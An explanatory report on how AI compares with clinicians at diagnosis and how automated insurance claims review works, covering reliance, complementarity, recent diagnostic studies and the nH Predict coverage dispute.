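# Human–AI complementarity and trust calibration in medical diagnosis and claims review

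## What are diagnosis and claims review, and what would working well together mean?

Medical diagnosis means inferring which condition explains a patient's symptoms. In health-insurance claims review, an insurer decides whether to pay for a treatment. AI systems now take part in both, and on some tasks they are more accurate than the professionals they advise. A doctor or reviewer who works with such a system has to decide in each case whether to follow it. The hospital or insurer also needs to know whether the professional and the AI together do better than either would alone.

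### The two jobs

A diagnosis usually starts with a complaint, such as chest pain. The clinician asks when it began, examines the patient and draws up a ranked list of possible causes, called a differential diagnosis. The clinician then revises the ranking using blood tests and scans, stops when one explanation is likely enough to act on, which can be well short of certainty, and may reconsider if treatment fails. Radiologists and pathologists do a narrower version of this work, reading an image or a tissue slide, often without meeting the patient.

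Researchers who test AI on the broader kind of diagnosis mostly use vignettes, which are short written cases. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, took their vignettes from an online platform where physicians uncover a patient's symptoms, records and test results piece by piece and then submit a diagnosis or a ranked list. They cite an estimate that diagnostic errors in real practice cause 795,000 deaths and permanent disabilities a year in the United States.

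In claims review, a doctor or hospital asks an insurer to pay for care, and a reviewer compares the request with the terms of the patient's plan. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health-policy research organization KFF, describes three points at which this happens. Prior authorization is the insurer's decision, before treatment, on whether it will pay. Concurrent review takes place while the patient is receiving care, and retrospective review takes place afterwards, when the bill arrives. At any of these points, the reviewer may have to decide an administrative question, whether the plan covers this kind of service, or a clinical one, whether this patient needs it. Insurers call the clinical question medical necessity, and the process of deciding it is usually called "utilization review", though state and federal definitions differ. An insurer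 could refuse to pay for a spinal scan on administrative grounds because the plan excludes the service, or on clinical grounds because the notes do not show the weeks of physiotherapy that the insurer's criteria require.

Diagnosis and claims review both involve large numbers of cases and incomplete records. A reviewer may turn down a valid request because one page of the notes is missing. In both jobs, one kind of mistake is usually much worse than the other. Missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering a biopsy that turns out to be unnecessary, and refusing a treatment the patient needs is usually worse than paying for one the patient doesn't need.

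In claims review, however, different errors hurt different parties. A wrong denial hurts the patient and saves the insurer money, at least until someone challenges it, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. A radiologist gains nothing by missing a tumor, though clinicians do have financial interests. Many earn more by providing more services, and KFF notes that AI-written visit records can help providers assign billing codes that pay better.

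Claims reviewers also work from written criteria, so another person can check their decisions against a text. The course of the disease eventually tests a diagnosis, but reviewers learn about mistaken denials through appeals, if patients make them. Patients can appeal first to the insurer and then, if they have private coverage in the United States, to an independent external reviewer.

The overturn rate, the share of appealed denials that are reversed, is a poor substitute for data on outcomes. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, patients appeal 50, and the appeal reviewers reverse 40. The overturn rate is 80%, but nobody has re-examined the other 950 denials, and patients probably do not choose at random which denials to appeal.

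### Counting the errors

Scoring a diagnostician, human or machine, requires a reference standard, which is the answer treated as correct. It may come from a biopsy, a follow-up months later or an expert panel. For the vignettes Zöller and colleagues used, each case's author supplied the answer and a panel vetted it. If the reference standard is wrong, every accuracy figure based on it is wrong to the same extent. In claims review, the natural candidates are a second opinion from independent clinicians or the result of an appeal, but neither shows whether the patient would have been better off with the treatment.

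A reference standard lets one sort cases into four boxes. The table shows a hypothetical AI system that screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the patient | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| AI clears the patient | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the system clears, here 810 of 900, also 90%. Overall accuracy is 90% as well, but accuracy can be misleading, because a system that cleared everybody would also be right 900 times in 1,000, with a sensitivity of zero. Only half of the 180 flagged patients are ill. Because the disease is uncommon, a 10% error rate among the 900 healthy people produces as many flags as a 90% success rate among the 100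 sick people.

The same table works for claims if the left column holds requests that fail the plan's criteria and the right column holds requests that meet them. In the 90 cases at the top right, the system would then refuse patients care that their plan owes them.

### Following advice and refusing it

In a 1997 paper on automation in general, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it. They used a third term, abuse, for managers and designers automating a function without regard for the effect on the people who still have to run the system. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which often occur because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is. A clinician who finds that half of the flags are false, as in the table above, may start to ignore them all.

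Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, turned this into a theory of appropriate reliance. Their examples came from outside medicine. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See's main distinction was between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a behavior. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it, since a busy operator may trust a system and still have no time to switch it on.

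Reliance is what a person does with AI advice, as distinct from the trust they report. Over-reliance, which much of the literature calls automation bias, means following wrong advice. Under-reliance means rejecting or underweighting correct advice.

These are hard to measure because when a doctor and an AI both say "pneumonia", an observer cannot tell whether the doctor followed the AI or would have said so anyway. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore have people answer, see the advice, then answer again, and count only the cases where the first answer and the advice disagree. They also point out that appropriate reliance depends on the kind of errors the AI makes. If its errors follow no pattern that a person could detect, people should always follow it when it is better than they are on average, and never when it is worse. Judging case by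 case helps only when some of the errors are systematic and people can learn to spot them.

Deferral is a different arrangement, in which the AI decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. For example, a system might clear the scans it scores as lowest-risk and send the others to a radiologist. Nobody weighs the AI's advice on the cases it decides. Knowing whether the person or the AI is more accurate doesn't settle whether a person should keep final authority over those cases, meaning the power to make the decision that takes effect.

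### Better than what?

Suppose a doctor working alone is right on 80 cases in 100, an AI is right on 90, and the doctor with the AI's advice is right on 86. The advice helped the doctor, but the hospital would have had more correct answers from the AI alone.

Augmentation means that a person with an AI performs better than the same person without it, and the example passes that test. Complementarity means that the two together perform better than the better of the two alone, and there the example fails, since 86 is less than 90. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition in terms of average error, or loss, L:

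L(together) < min{ L(person), L(AI) }

A score of 86 could arise as follows. Suppose the 100 cases are yes-or-no questions. The doctor and the AI are both right on 74 and both wrong on 4, while only the AI is right on 16 and only the doctor on 6. They therefore disagree on 22 cases, the only ones where the advice can change the doctor's answer. If the doctor accepts the AI's answer on 9 of the 16 cases where it is right and resists it on 3 of the 6 where it is wrong, the score is 74 + 9 + 3 = 86, with 7 cases of under-reliance and 3 of over-reliance. Always accepting the advice would settle 16 of the disagreements correctly and give a score of 90. A doctor who always knew whom to believe would score 96. To achieve complementarity, this doctor must score above 90, which means settling at least 17 of the 22 disagreements correctly.

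Experiments have produced both patterns. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which uses the word "synergy" for complementarity, describes an experiment that applied the same design to several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, which is augmentation only. When the task was to classify images of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%, which is complementarity.

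Many studies report only augmentation, the weaker result. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) explains that it is weak because a person can improve just by always following an AI that is better than they are. It is then unclear why the person is there, unless law or ethics requires one. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled experiments and found augmentation on average but not complementarity.

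Complementarity has limits as a goal, though. As Ferrario and colleagues stress, it is relative, so a poor doctor and a poor AI can achieve it by performing slightly better together than either does alone, even if the result is still poor. It can hold for patients overall and fail for a subgroup. It doesn't account for the time and effort that the collaboration takes. And one can establish it only once the right answers are known, so it can't guide the doctor's decision about a current patient.

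### Two kinds of calibration

The doctor needs a sense of how likely the AI is to be right in the current case. Two different properties are relevant to this, and both are called calibration.

Model calibration is how closely an AI's predicted probabilities match the frequencies people later observe. If a system gives each of 100 scans an 80% chance of showing a tumor, and 80 of them do, it is well calibrated at that score. Trust calibration means that a person matches their reliance on the AI to how likely it is to be right on the case at hand.

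Good model calibration and good trust calibration can exist without each other. A radiologist who accepts every finding from that well-calibrated system, whether the score is 95% or 55%, has badly calibrated trust. If a system reports 95% certainty on findings that prove correct only 70% of the time, a radiologist who has followed up enough of them to treat "95%" as 70%, and who checks them accordingly, has well-calibrated trust in a badly calibrated model.

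Reliance has to match reliability on the case at hand, not just on average. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and has an AI that is right 90% of the time. If the doctor followed the AI on a random nine cases in ten, reliance would seem to match reliability, but the expected accuracy would be 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 80% = 89%, slightly worse than the AI alone.

Lee and See used "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and a system's capabilities. They added resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment or only to the system as a whole. A radiologist who trusts an AI on large tumors but doubts it on small ones, because its record differs between them, has specific trust. In this report, trust calibration requires all three.

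### Where an advantage could come from

A second opinion that always agrees with the first can't improve on it, however accurate it is. Complementarity is therefore possible only if the person is sometimes right where the AI is wrong. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) trace such differences to two causes in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*.

One cause is that the person and the AI have different information. An AI that reads chest X-rays works from the image, while the radiologist may also have read the medical record and talked with the patient. In claims review, a reviewer who phones the treating doctor can learn something that is not in the file. The other cause is that the person and the AI have different skills in handling the same information. Hemmer and colleagues write that an AI can process far more data than a person and detect smaller variations in it, while people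 can learn a task from a few examples and apply a general understanding of how the world works.

Different errors are the third thing to look for, and the one researchers can measure directly. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had people and image-recognition networks label 4,800 images with varying amounts of visual noise added. In the main analysis, the estimated correlation between a person's judgments and a network's was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A person and a network were therefore more likely to catch each other's mistakes than two people or two networks were.

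Something similar holds for written medical cases, at least with models from 2024 or earlier. Zöller and colleagues gave 2,133 vignettes to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The correct diagnosis was missing from a model's list of five in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician gave the correct diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases a model missed, even though four of the five models beat the average physician overall.

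Both studies combined the answers by formula, so no doctor had to look at a model's list and decide whether to believe it. The results therefore measure the potential for complementarity, but not whether people can achieve it.

The room for complementarity also depends on how good the AI is. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this with two thresholds of AI capability: one above which the advice helps the person more than its misuse hurts, and another above which it is better to leave the person out. Complementarity is possible only if the first threshold is lower than the second. In the model, the thresholds move closer together as the AI's information overlaps more with the person's, and with enough overlap the gap disappears.

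## Where does AI outperform clinicians at diagnosis, and where does it not?

On written cases, language models now usually score higher than the doctors they are compared with. Much of the recent evidence comes from three studies published in 2026. One used the records of emergency patients, another put an AI agent inside a simulated hospital record system, and the third had AI and doctors investigate difficult published cases step by step. All three tested the AI on text, and none on live patients.

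### Emergency patients, read from the record

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced internal medicine physicians on 76 patients from the emergency room of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The team used an earlier version, o1-preview, in its other experiments, and Fortune (2026) and some other outlets mistakenly named it as the model in this one.

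The preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in more detail. The team picked patients at random from those admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care over a two-week period. It then took the text available at three stages. At triage, this was mainly the nurse's note, the main complaint and the vital signs. The second stage added the emergency physician's notes, blood results and imaging reports, and the third added the admitting team's notes. The model and the two physicians worked from the same text, and each produced a ranked list of up to five possible diagnoses.

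Two other physicians graded the lists. They had already determined each patient's final diagnosis from the whole record, including follow-up visits. Software put every list into the same format, and when asked to guess whether a person or an AI had written a list, the graders nearly always said they couldn't tell. A list counted as correct if it contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

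| Text available | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 succeeded on 51 of the 76 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. By admission, it led the better physician by only two patients, 62 to 60. The team found significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission. The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available, which is also when a hospital has most use for a quick second opinion.

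Memorization is unlikely to explain the result, because these were private hospital records. The notes were also unedited, and Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, told Michigan Public that his big conclusion was that the model could cope with messy data from a working emergency department (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026).

The percentages make the grading look more exact than it was, because the two graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists before discussing their differences. The comparison physicians were internists, who don't normally work in an emergency room. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions are often more about urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient should go next than about naming the disease.

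In the later stages, o1 and the two physicians were also reading the conclusions of clinicians who had seen the patient. The triage record included a presumptive diagnosis, the emergency physician's notes included that doctor's reasoning, and the admission notes included an assessment and a plan. This was fair to both sides, but it means the study compared o1 with other readers of the chart, not with the doctors who wrote it.

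### Published cases

The same team tested o1-preview on several sets of written cases. The best known are the clinicopathological conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, difficult teaching cases in which an expert reasons toward a diagnosis that the hospital has since confirmed. On 143 of them, the model listed the correct diagnosis 78.3% of the time and put it first in 52%. The model could have seen some of these published cases during training, so the team compared cases from before and after the end of its training data. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but there were so few later cases that the check could have missed a modest effect.

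o1-preview's lead over physicians varied by task. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, its median score was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources. On six older diagnostic cases that have never been publicly released, the scores were 97% and 74%, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. In a third set of cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than attending physicians or residents at including the diagnoses too dangerous to miss in its first list of possibilities.

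All these cases present the facts already assembled. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Microsoft researchers (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tried to remove that advantage by turning 304 cases from the same journal into an exercise that begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI then asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a single diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case and reveals a finding only when asked for it. Another model, the Judge, grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5. Even a 4 counts as correct because treatment would stay largely the same.

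MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading explanation, one watches the cost and one checks the output for errors. In a 2025 preprint, the system used OpenAI's o3 and reached 85.5% accuracy at its most thorough setting, while physicians with a median of 12 years' experience averaged 20%.

The peer-reviewed version, published in *Science* in October 2026, reported a smaller gap. MAI-DxO solved 83.2% of the cases, while generalist physicians who could consult reference materials solved 36.1%, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). Specialists or whole teams would normally handle these cases, but UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, relaying TechCrunch, notes that no specialists took part. In a hospital,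 a generalist working alone would have referred these patients, so the 36.1% score is not evidence of poor practice.

Most of the accuracy seems to come from the underlying model. GPT-5 with a short, plain prompt scored 78.9%. The simulated panel added about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost of tests, $8,400 per case, by roughly $3,000. It improved the accuracy of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, far more, from 46.4% to nearly 69%.

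The scoring is reasonably reliable. In the preprint, the Judge ran on o3, the same model as the system it graded, which could have favored the AI. But when Microsoft's physicians regraded 56 of the AI's answers and 56 of the doctors', they disagreed with five of the Judge's grades and considered four of those too strict.

Memorization is harder to rule out here than in the Boston study. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 newest cases during development, partly because many were published after the tested models' training data ended. This precaution is less effective for newer models, which are trained on more recent text. The best results in the published version came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, whose training data may include some of those 56 cases.

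The published version also included 325 emergency patients, on whom MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026), clinicians reviewed the recorded diagnoses of 71 of these patients and corrected 13, or 18%. If the unreviewed records had the same error rate, a perfect diagnostician would match only about 82% of the recorded diagnoses. A score of 80% would then be hard to interpret, because some of the answers marked correct would match errors in the record.

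### An agent in a simulated hospital

MIRA, an AI agent from a team at Dresden University of Technology, questions simulated patients, requests examination findings, orders tests, diagnoses, prescribes drugs and decides whether to admit them. The team's paper, *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026), reports that MIRA diagnosed more accurately than the physician comparison groups in retrospective simulations built from real cases.

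*Nature* published *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) with the referees' reports, which describe the first draft and its problems. The team had selected 574 emergency cases covering eight diagnoses, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pancreatic cancer. Physicians worked through 311 of them in the same simulated system as the agent. The reference standard was the hospital's discharge diagnosis. Software based on GPT-4o did the scoring, and the agent ran on the same family of models.

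The referees objected to the comparison group, which had four residents and two subspecialists but no emergency physicians. The published comparison is stronger. Topol's *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* describes a group of four board-certified physicians, who were compared directly with MIRA, and a second group of two board-certified physicians and two residents.

Another objection is that a scoring rule can create a gap between people and machines. In the first draft, the agent matched 94.6% of patients' existing medications and the physicians matched 5.1%. The agent's instructions required it to list every drug, while doctors often wrote "continue home meds", common hospital shorthand that the software scored as zero matches. The agent also requested 51.1% of the blood tests in the original records, against 34.6% for the physicians. The draft treated this as better test selection, but a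 referee noted that it could equally reflect a lower threshold for ordering tests.

One weakness of the simulation is that it returned "N/A" when MIRA or a physician asked for a test that the real patient never had. Nori and colleagues tried the same approach in pilot studies for Microsoft's simulation, but dropped it because players could infer from an unavailable result that the line of inquiry was unproductive. Their Gatekeeper instead generates a plausible result, which avoids this leak but adds findings that nobody observed.

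MIRA's cases came from MIMIC-IV, a research database of anonymized hospital records, and Microsoft's emergency cases came from its emergency-department counterpart. Researchers must apply for access to both, so the models are less likely to have memorized these cases than journal cases, though it is still possible. Both databases contain records from Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital in the o1 study. The three emergency comparisons therefore all depend on how clinicians at one academic hospital in Boston write their notes, and do not independently confirm one another.

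### Images and sound

None of the results above measure how well models read scans, because a model given an imaging report is working from a radiologist's conclusions. Brodeur and colleagues warn that general models appeared more limited with images and other non-text material, citing work dated 2024 and 2025. The models in that work are now old, so it is unclear whether a current general model can match a radiologist on a difficult scan, and a score on written cases doesn't establish that it can.

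AI built for one kind of image has its own evidence, including the mammography trials that a later section covers.

Early signs suggest that general models can use audio and images as well as text. In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) tested an AI agent in four simulated medical emergencies that required it to interpret all three as events unfolded. The agent stabilized the patients and solved complex cases. They compared it with more than 14,000 runs by medical students and with one expert emergency physician. This is good evidence that a model can manage such a scenario, but four scenarios and one expert are too few to rank it against experienced doctors. The images in a training simulation are also chosen for teaching.

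### Does a better score mean better diagnosis?

If these results hold up at other hospitals, a language model is better than many physicians at naming a disease once someone has written down the findings. That is a large part of diagnosis, and the part that textbooks and examinations have always emphasized. Whether AI is better at diagnosis as a whole also depends on how it compares with physicians on the parts that the written case leaves out.

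One of these is taking the history. Microsoft's Gatekeeper gives truthful answers in clinical language. MIRA's simulated patient was another language model, restricted to what the original record contained, and a referee observed that this reduces history-taking to retrieving facts from a file. A real patient may forget a drug, understate how much they drink or describe chest pain as indigestion. The most relevant evidence is on AMIE, Google's conversational medical system, which earlier studies had tested on trained patient actors. A release on Nature Asia (2026) reports that AMIE matched physicians in reasoning about management and gave more precise treatments and investigations. But The Next Web notes that the patients in the 2026 study were simulated and communicated only in text. AI may well be good at taking histories, but the evidence so far comes mostly from patients who answer the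 questions they are asked.

Clinicians lead on physical examination by default, because the AI systems had no means of performing one. MIRA requested examination findings from the patient's record, and a clinician had obtained those findings by pressing on the abdomen and listening to the chest.

The triage results are evidence that a model can do well with very little information, but they don't show how well it does when the information is wrong. A medication list may have been copied forward from a previous visit, for example, or everyone may have repeated a mistaken first diagnosis. The Boston notes may have contained such errors, but nobody added any deliberately or counted how often the model followed them. The simulated cases are even less likely to be misleading, because Microsoft's Gatekeeper generates made-up results that are consistent with the rest of the case, and the MIRA team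 removed patients whose diagnosis was ambiguous. One referee suggested changing the simulated patient's language and personality to see whether the agent still performed as well.

None of the three studies rewarded a decision to give no answer. The o1 study accepted up to five diagnoses and gave full credit if one was right, with no penalty for the others. In a hospital, each of those others might lead to a scan or a biopsy. Peter Brodeur said in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model could get the top diagnosis right and still suggest unnecessary tests that might harm the patient. Microsoft's exercise did count the cost of tests. In the preprint, o3 without the simulated panel spent $7,850 per case and the physicians spent $2,963. But the models and physicians still had to finish with a diagnosis, even if the best answer was to wait a week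 or say that the evidence was insufficient.

The emergency studies share a related gap because they included only admitted patients. They therefore measure something close to sensitivity but very little about specificity (see the four-box table in the previous section). Most emergency departments also see many people who can safely go home, and much of the work is distinguishing them from those who can't.

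The studies didn't test clinicians on handling false records or holding back a diagnosis, so they don't show that clinicians do either better than AI. Doctors certainly make both kinds of mistake. The comparison may also have understated how well physicians perform. One of MIRA's referees argued that the simulated record system suited an AI better than a person, who normally works with the patient in the room and colleagues nearby.

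Results on written cases therefore don't establish that AI improves diagnosis in practice, but they are strong enough to justify testing this directly. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess plan such a study. Consenting patients will talk to MAI-DxO alongside their usual care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

### The models keep changing

A common and correct reply to these doubts is that the models in the studies are already out of date. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, but the paper about it came out in April 2026, after several newer generations had replaced it. The Decoder notes that MIRA and AMIE also ran on base models that were outdated when *Nature* published the studies.

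Improvements in newer models strengthen the case for AI on the tasks where it already leads. On Microsoft's 304 cases, GPT-4o scored 49.3% and o3, a later model, scored 78.6%. A doctor who found a chatbot unreliable in 2024 has little reason to assume that the same is true now. The improvements also weaken older evidence against AI, including the warning about images, which may describe a limit that newer models have passed. It is less clear that accuracy on these cases will keep rising. GPT-5 scored 78.9%, almost the same as o3, although the two figures come from different versions of the study and are only roughly comparable.

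Testing a newer model on the same written cases doesn't fix the test's flaws, however. Someone else has still taken the history and examined the patient, and the people who went home are still missing from the sample. A better model also can't get much further ahead on a set of cases where the answer key is sometimes wrong. With published cases, newer models make one problem worse, because their training data is likely to contain more of the answers.

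### Task by task

In the table, "untested" means that the studies above did not compare the two sides on that task.

| Task | Which side leads | Evidence | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing likely diagnoses from triage notes | AI | Brodeur and colleagues: 67.1% against 55.3% and 50.0%, 76 admitted patients | o1 |
| Listing likely diagnoses from admission notes | AI slightly, possibly by chance | Same patients: 81.6% against 78.9% and 69.7% | o1 |
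| Including the diagnoses too dangerous to miss | Neither clearly | Brodeur and colleagues: no significant difference on teaching cases | o1-preview |
| Choosing the next step in written cases | AI | Brodeur and colleagues: median 89% against 34%, five cases | o1-preview |
| Investigating difficult published cases step by step | AI over generalists, specialists untested | ICT&health, on MAI-DxO: 83.2% against 36.1% | MAI-DxO, with best results on GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 |
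| Working up eight common emergency diagnoses in a simulated record | AI over the physicians tested | TU Dresden, on MIRA: higher diagnostic accuracy | MIRA, on GPT-4o in the first draft |
| Managing simulated emergencies with sound and images | Unsettled | Meincke and colleagues: AI competent in four scenarios, one expert for comparison | A multimodal language model |
| Reading difficult scans with a general model | Unsettled | Brodeur and colleagues cite weaker results on non-text material | Models from 2025 or earlier |
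| Taking a history from a real patient | Untested | Simulated patients only | MIRA, MAI-DxO, AMIE |
| Examining the patient | Clinicians, by default | The AI received findings that clinicians had recorded | All of the text-based systems |
| Noticing that a record is wrong | Untested | No study planted errors in the records | None |
| Declining to give a diagnosis | Untested | Scoring gave no credit for it | None |

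## What does automated claims review do well, and where does it go wrong?

Automated claims review is quick and works well for requests that clearly meet an insurer's criteria, as most do. It is riskier when software helps refuse care or decide when care should stop. Outsiders mostly can't tell how often these decisions are wrong, because most public data only show which denials patients challenged and how those challenges ended.

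Insurers already use these tools widely. In a 2024 survey of large US health insurers by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, 37% reported using AI for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims (cited in Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, a brief on their Stanford team's *Health Affairs* article).

### One request, step by step

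Suppose an 80-year-old woman breaks her hip. After surgery, the hospital wants to send her to a skilled nursing facility, where nurses and therapists will help her walk again. She has a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer provides her coverage with money from Medicare, the US government's program for people who are 65 or older or disabled. The insurer won't pay for the facility without prior authorization.

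AI may handle a patient's case before the insurer receives it. Insurers have no direct access to medical records, so they rely on summaries that non-clinical staff often prepare, as Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) explains. Those staff can use AI to find the relevant notes, fill in the form and check that nothing is missing.

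At the insurer, software may check again that the request is complete and then extract relevant facts, such as the date of the operation and how far she can walk. It compares those facts with the plan's criteria. If she clearly qualifies, it can approve the stay immediately. Otherwise it passes the request to a reviewer, sometimes with a summary of the evidence and a recommendation to deny. Once she is in the facility, another program may forecast how many days she will need, and a reviewer decides during concurrent review whether the plan should keep paying.

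| Step | Possible mistake | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking completeness | Overlooks a page that is in the file | Check the file by hand |
| Extracting facts | Copies an outdated note | Have a clinician read the same record |
| Matching facts to criteria | Applies last year's policy | Have independent reviewers decide the same request |
| Approving | Pays for care the patient doesn't need | Re-review a sample of approvals |
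| Flagging for denial | Leaves out the fact that justifies the care | Re-review a sample of denials without the AI's summary |
| Forecasting length of stay | Misses that the patient lives alone | Compare with the days that similar patients needed |

Extraction is among the easiest steps to test, because the right answer is in the record. Matching is harder to test, because two careful reviewers may disagree about whether a patient needs skilled care every day. Insurers could measure accuracy at each step, but Mello and colleagues write that many don't document it, and that evidence of how well the tools work is still scarce. One large insurer had about 1,000 AI tools, which Mello and colleagues consider too many to oversee properly.

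### The case for automation

Automation can help most with approvals. Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy, so most patients are waiting for a request to be approved. If software can approve these requests immediately, a patient with a broken hip can leave the hospital sooner and reviewers have more time for difficult requests. Mello and colleagues want insurers to attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals.

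Another argument for automated review is that a program applying a fixed rule treats two identical requests alike, while human reviewers may not. The existing process does look uneven. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), covers 19 insurers in June 2024. Together they denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility, but individual insurers' rates ranged from 0.4% to 23%.

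Some of that spread may reflect differences between the insurers' patients, and each insurer had its own mix of staff, contractors and software. Measuring the consistency of human reviewers properly would require giving several of them the same files and counting how often they agreed. Still, Mello and colleagues cite evidence that human reviewers and older, non-AI programs make many wrong decisions, so it is fairer to compare AI with them than with a perfect reviewer.

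Consistency helps only if the rule is right, though. A reviewer who misunderstands the criteria affects only the files they handle, while the same mistake in a program affects every file it reviews. Insurers could address this concern with data, but Michelle Mello told Stanford Health Policy that they haven't shared the information that would support the benefits they claim.

Approval rates are so high that a program that approved everything would have agreed with the plans' decisions more than 93% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore as misleading here as it is in diagnosing an uncommon disease, and an insurer needs separate error rates for approvals and denials.

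### Learning from past denials

An insurer's past decisions provide many examples for training a model, but some of those decisions were wrong. HHS OIG found that insurers denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. If many of the denials to nursing home residents were mistakes, a model trained on them would learn to count living in a nursing home against a patient. The model would still score well if the insurer tested it against the same records, because the mistaken denials would be part of the reference standard.

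Appeals correct only a small part of the wrong denials in the training data. Suppose 500 of 1,000 past denials were wrong. If patients appeal 120 of the 1,000 and win 98, which is close to the Medicare Advantage rates for 2023, at most 98 of the wrong denials change to approvals in the data. At least 402 stay in the data as examples of good decisions. Independent clinicians could review old files again and supply better answers, which would cost more but would not simply repeat the insurer's mistakes.

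Mello and colleagues describe a related problem with tools that predict whether an appeal will succeed. Such a tool may base its prediction on the insurer's past behavior. An insurer that seldom reverses a certain kind of denial would then see little risk in issuing more of them. Staff can also add to the errors, because some models keep learning from the outputs that users accept, and a hurried reviewer may accept a wrong one.

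### A forecast used as a limit

The best-known dispute over AI in claims review concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary naviHealth. It estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving the hospital by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

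A forecast like this can be accurate on average and still be a bad limit on coverage. Suppose ten patients who look alike in the data need 10, 12, 14, 15, 17, 19, 22, 25, 30 and 46 days. A forecast of 21 days matches their average exactly, but if the plan stops paying after day 21, four of the ten lose coverage too early, one of them by 25 days. More data would help, but Stanford Health Policy points out that tools that assess when a patient can go home rarely have information about who will be there to help.

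Using the forecast as a coverage limit also makes its mistakes harder to see. If coverage ends on day 21, many patients who need longer will leave that day. Later records will then seem to confirm the forecast, and a model trained on them will predict how long insurers pay, which may be shorter than patients need.

A proposed class action that began in November 2023 concerns whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict this way. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict to deny care in breach of its contracts with patients. Their complaint, quoted in *UnitedHealth Group’s ‘Flawed’ AI Model Wrongfully Denies Elderly Patients Post-Acute Care Coverage*, also alleges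 that the company disciplines and fires employees who deviate from the tool's forecast.

InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the health news outlet STAT that managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast. For a 21-day forecast, 1% is about five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, it left almost no room for clinical judgment. If it applied to the average across many patients, staff could extend one stay only by shortening others.

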